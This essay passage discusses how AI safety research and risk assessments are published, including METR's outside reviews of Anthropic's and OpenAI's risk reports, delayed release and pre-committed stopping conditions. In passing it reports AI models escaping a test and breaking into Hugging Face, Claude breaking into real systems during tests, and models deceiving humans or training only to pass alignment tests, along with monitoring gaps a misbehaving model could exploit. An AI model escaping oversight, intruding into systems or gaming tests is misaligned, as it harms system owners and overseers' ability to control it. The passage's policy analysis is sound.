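The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer. Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 as a way to give AI goals that nobody can write as a formula. In 2022, OpenAI used it to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, came out that November and set off a rush of investment in AI. Christiano later defended the research, arguing that holding it back would at best have slowed progress for a while and made later progress more abrupt.

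Interpretability offers a smaller example. Anthropic's researchers had described induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), another group used a task based on this ability to find weaknesses in a rival type of network, then designed a better network.

Such clear cases are rare, though they may be undercounted because companies seldom reveal where their ideas came from. Many alignment results have no obvious use for a capabilities team. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued in 2023 that the case for publishing differs between interpretability projects. They recommended widely publishing work with little potential to advance capabilities, and showing riskier work to a few trusted people first.

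### Publishing methods that failed

Both examples involved something that worked. A failed method is usually safer to publish, but that depends on what it failed to do.

Other companies would like to know when a training method fails to speed up learning. Suppose a company has five equally promising ideas for faster training, only one of which works, and needs a year to test each. Finding the one that works will take three years on average. If somebody else publishes a failure that rules out one of the four that don't work, the average falls to two and a half years.

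Publishing Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders carried much less risk. Learning that a probe performs poorly on unfamiliar jailbreaks is unlikely to help anyone train a stronger model faster. Failed defences carry a different risk. If a company discovers that its monitoring misses a certain kind of sabotage, an attacker or a misbehaving model that reads about it could exploit the gap until it is fixed. The company would be wise to fix the gap before publishing.

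A team that worries, as MIRI did, about helping capabilities research could still describe a failure to someone who has agreed to keep it confidential.

### Trusted outside reviewers

Reviewers like those Conjecture had in mind could look for flaws as well as judge what was safe to publish. In the earlier model of detection, if trusted reviewers found flaws at a quarter of the rate of all potential outside critics, the average time to find a flaw would fall from 2.5 years to 1.67 years without anything becoming public.

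The best recent evidence about such reviews concerns AI companies' claims that their models are safe, not research bets. Anthropic publishes risk reports with some material redacted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was part of ARC until December 2023, has reviewed several of these reports with access to more than the public sees. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw drafts both with and without the redactions.

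In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this claim.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Three METR staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the argument for the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from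 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. Jurkovic and colleagues read them and thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

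METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers could notice a weak argument but could not see any evidence Anthropic had overlooked or left out. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

Reviewers can learn more by testing a system themselves. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported similar findings at OpenAI after a three-week test by one of its employees and one from Redwood. For a secret research bet, the equivalent would be letting reviewers test the method against a baseline they choose.

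Preparing for a reviewer can also help insiders find problems themselves. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its model Claude broke into real computer systems during tests, and had found three. The search missed some transcripts, which staff found only while assembling material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains.

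### What reviewers may see and publish

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to its own employees' access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

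| Level | What reviewers see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Their findings, after redactions that they can dispute in public |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Much the same as at the second level |

The first level is much less useful to outsiders because reviewers need approval to publish, so outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer found nothing wrong or wasn't allowed to publish. At the third level, Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. A reviewer assessing a research bet might need to examine that design.

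Companies also choose their own reviewers, and a reviewer who hopes to be invited back may soften a criticism. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. Reviewers can also leak secrets accidentally. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

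### Publishing a verdict without the evidence

A company or its reviewers can publish a conclusion without the evidence for it. Readers then have to trust the judgement of whoever saw the evidence and the accuracy of a short summary.

Anthropic's August report shows how much detail a public summary can lose. Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but gave readers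 little idea how close that estimate was to two.

From mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. It also found it plausible that the models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

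METR could publish these conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints METR's statement on the redactions in German. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what was left out.

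Anthropic did not dispute METR's main finding. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. His agreement makes the finding more credible, but it doesn't let other researchers check the calculation or find an error that both METR and Anthropic missed.

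Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote ARC's first report and now works at METR, doubts that private judgements are enough. She notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. Auditors can check a company's accounts because accountants have agreed on what the figures mean, but alignment researchers have no such agreement yet. Cotra thinks they can't develop standards if they have to rely on judgements nobody can inspect.

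The same objection applies to research bets. If a trusted reviewer had read MIRI's private work in 2019 and announced that it looked promising, donors would have learned something, but a researcher with a different idea of what counts as promising would have had no evidence or reasoning to evaluate.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers need a company's staff to explain the material under review. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let METR staff, and a Redwood employee working for METR, study its models at its offices for six days, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* describes. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation.

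On 9 October, OpenAI publicly defended its dismissal of Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Its research leaders wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the full statement, which doesn't specify what information was involved.

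The researchers gave a different account, reported in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

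Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had a serious reason for the firings that it could not properly disclose, or used a confidentiality rule against employees it found inconvenient. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi describes the letter's request for clear rules on how OpenAI employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would help whichever account is true. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

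Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make other employees more cautious. An engineer who is unsure of the rules can answer a reviewer's questions as briefly as possible, and the reviewer may never know what else to ask. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had described a similar problem to Fortune (2024), a "chilling effect" on people there who tried to publish research on the risks of general AI. Cooperation with METR did not stop altogether, since METR published its test of OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October.

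### Delayed release and Google DeepMind's rules

Under a delay, everyone eventually sees the full result, but competitors get less benefit from it. The earlier model, with rates of *a* = 0.4 per year for insiders and *b* = 0.8 for outsiders, gives a rough idea of the cost. If outsiders have to wait *D* years to see the work, the expected time to discovery is

(1 − e^(−*aD*)) / *a* + e^(−*aD*) / (*a* + *b*).

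| Delay before outsiders see the work | Expected time to discovery |
|---|---|
| None | 0.83 years |
| 6 months | 1.14 years |
| 2 years | 1.75 years |
| Permanent | 2.5 years |

A six-month delay therefore does much less harm than permanent secrecy. But the model measures the delay from the start of the bet, and an embargo usually starts when a paper is ready. A team that works for 18 months before submitting a paper and then waits six more months has hidden the flaw in its bet from outsiders for two years.

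The *Financial Times*, citing current and former staff, reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. The company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. The staff said the company had grown more reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made Google's Gemini model look worse than its rivals.

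It is less clear how the rules apply to safety research. One person told the newspaper that Google DeepMind had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like a hostile act. Someone close to Google DeepMind replied that it does not block papers on security flaws and routinely publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have published a rule that exempts safety work.

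Google DeepMind's interpretability team released the negative results on sparse autoencoders days before the newspaper's report, and announced its broader change of direction that December. So the company let researchers criticise their own methods in public. But the experiments used Gemma 2, a model anyone can download, and did not make Gemini look unsafe, so they are weak evidence about what would happen to a paper that did.

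### Stopping conditions written in advance

A team can decide at the start what evidence would make it give up, and share that condition with outsiders without revealing its method. For example, it could commit in writing to moving half its staff to other work unless, within 18 months, its system solves at least 20 of 50 problems chosen by a donor. The donor would then learn whether the team met its own standard.

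AI companies have tried something comparable for dangerous models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a public statement of how the company will handle growing risks. Version 3, adopted in 2026, dropped Anthropic's earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance of safety. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed this among the company's failings. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that the company can change the policy whenever it likes, so everything depends on trust.

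Amodei's argument also applies to research to some extent. A team may learn halfway through that its original test was badly chosen, and it would be silly to abandon a good idea because it failed that test. But teams are most tempted to rewrite a condition when they are about to fail it. One remedy is to let the team change its conditions as often as it likes, but have it give every version to a donor or board member, along with the reason for the change.

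A team that wants to keep even the condition secret could publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the document that states the condition. The hash reveals practically nothing about a sufficiently long document. If the team later releases the text, anyone can use the hash to check that it has not been altered. This would prove when the team set the condition, but if the team failed, it could still stay silent and never release the text.

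Vague conditions are harder to fix. Anthropic divides its case about misalignment into numbered claims, which gives reviewers something specific to examine. But the contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) includes claims that certain kinds of misalignment are "somewhat unlikely" or that harm is "likely to be mitigated". A single observation could rarely refute claims like these.

### A planned alignment journal

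Journals offer outside review to teams that are willing to publish but can't find a suitable venue. In *An Alignment Journal*, managing editors Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announce a peer-reviewed journal that will begin with foundational work, such as theories of agents and formal safety proofs. They want papers that deserve closer examination than a blog post gets but are unlikely to suit a machine learning conference, for instance because they don't improve on a well-known benchmark score.

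The editors plan to pay reviewers because they consider good reviewers' attention the scarcest resource. Each accepted paper will come with a "reviewer abstract", in which reviewers explain who should read the paper, what it contributes and its main weaknesses. These abstracts could be particularly useful for ambiguous failures. For example, someone who had examined MIRI's abandoned designs might have been able to write that two of them failed for a general reason, while the third was dropped only for lack of time.

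The announcement doesn't mention negative results. Its main test is whether a paper is sound and deepens understanding, which a well-explained failure could pass. Using registered reports would commit the editors more firmly to publishing failures. But paying reviewers doesn't help with failures that nobody writes up, which include most of the null results in the political science archive. The editors could offer a short format for failures, or pay authors as well.

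The journal won't resolve the worry about capabilities either. Its ethics review will cover only demonstrable, immediate harms, and the editors think a journal should not be too confident in judging a paper's long-term effects. A theory that might speed up AI in five or ten years, the sort of risk Soares had in mind, would probably pass, so its authors would still have to decide whether to submit it.
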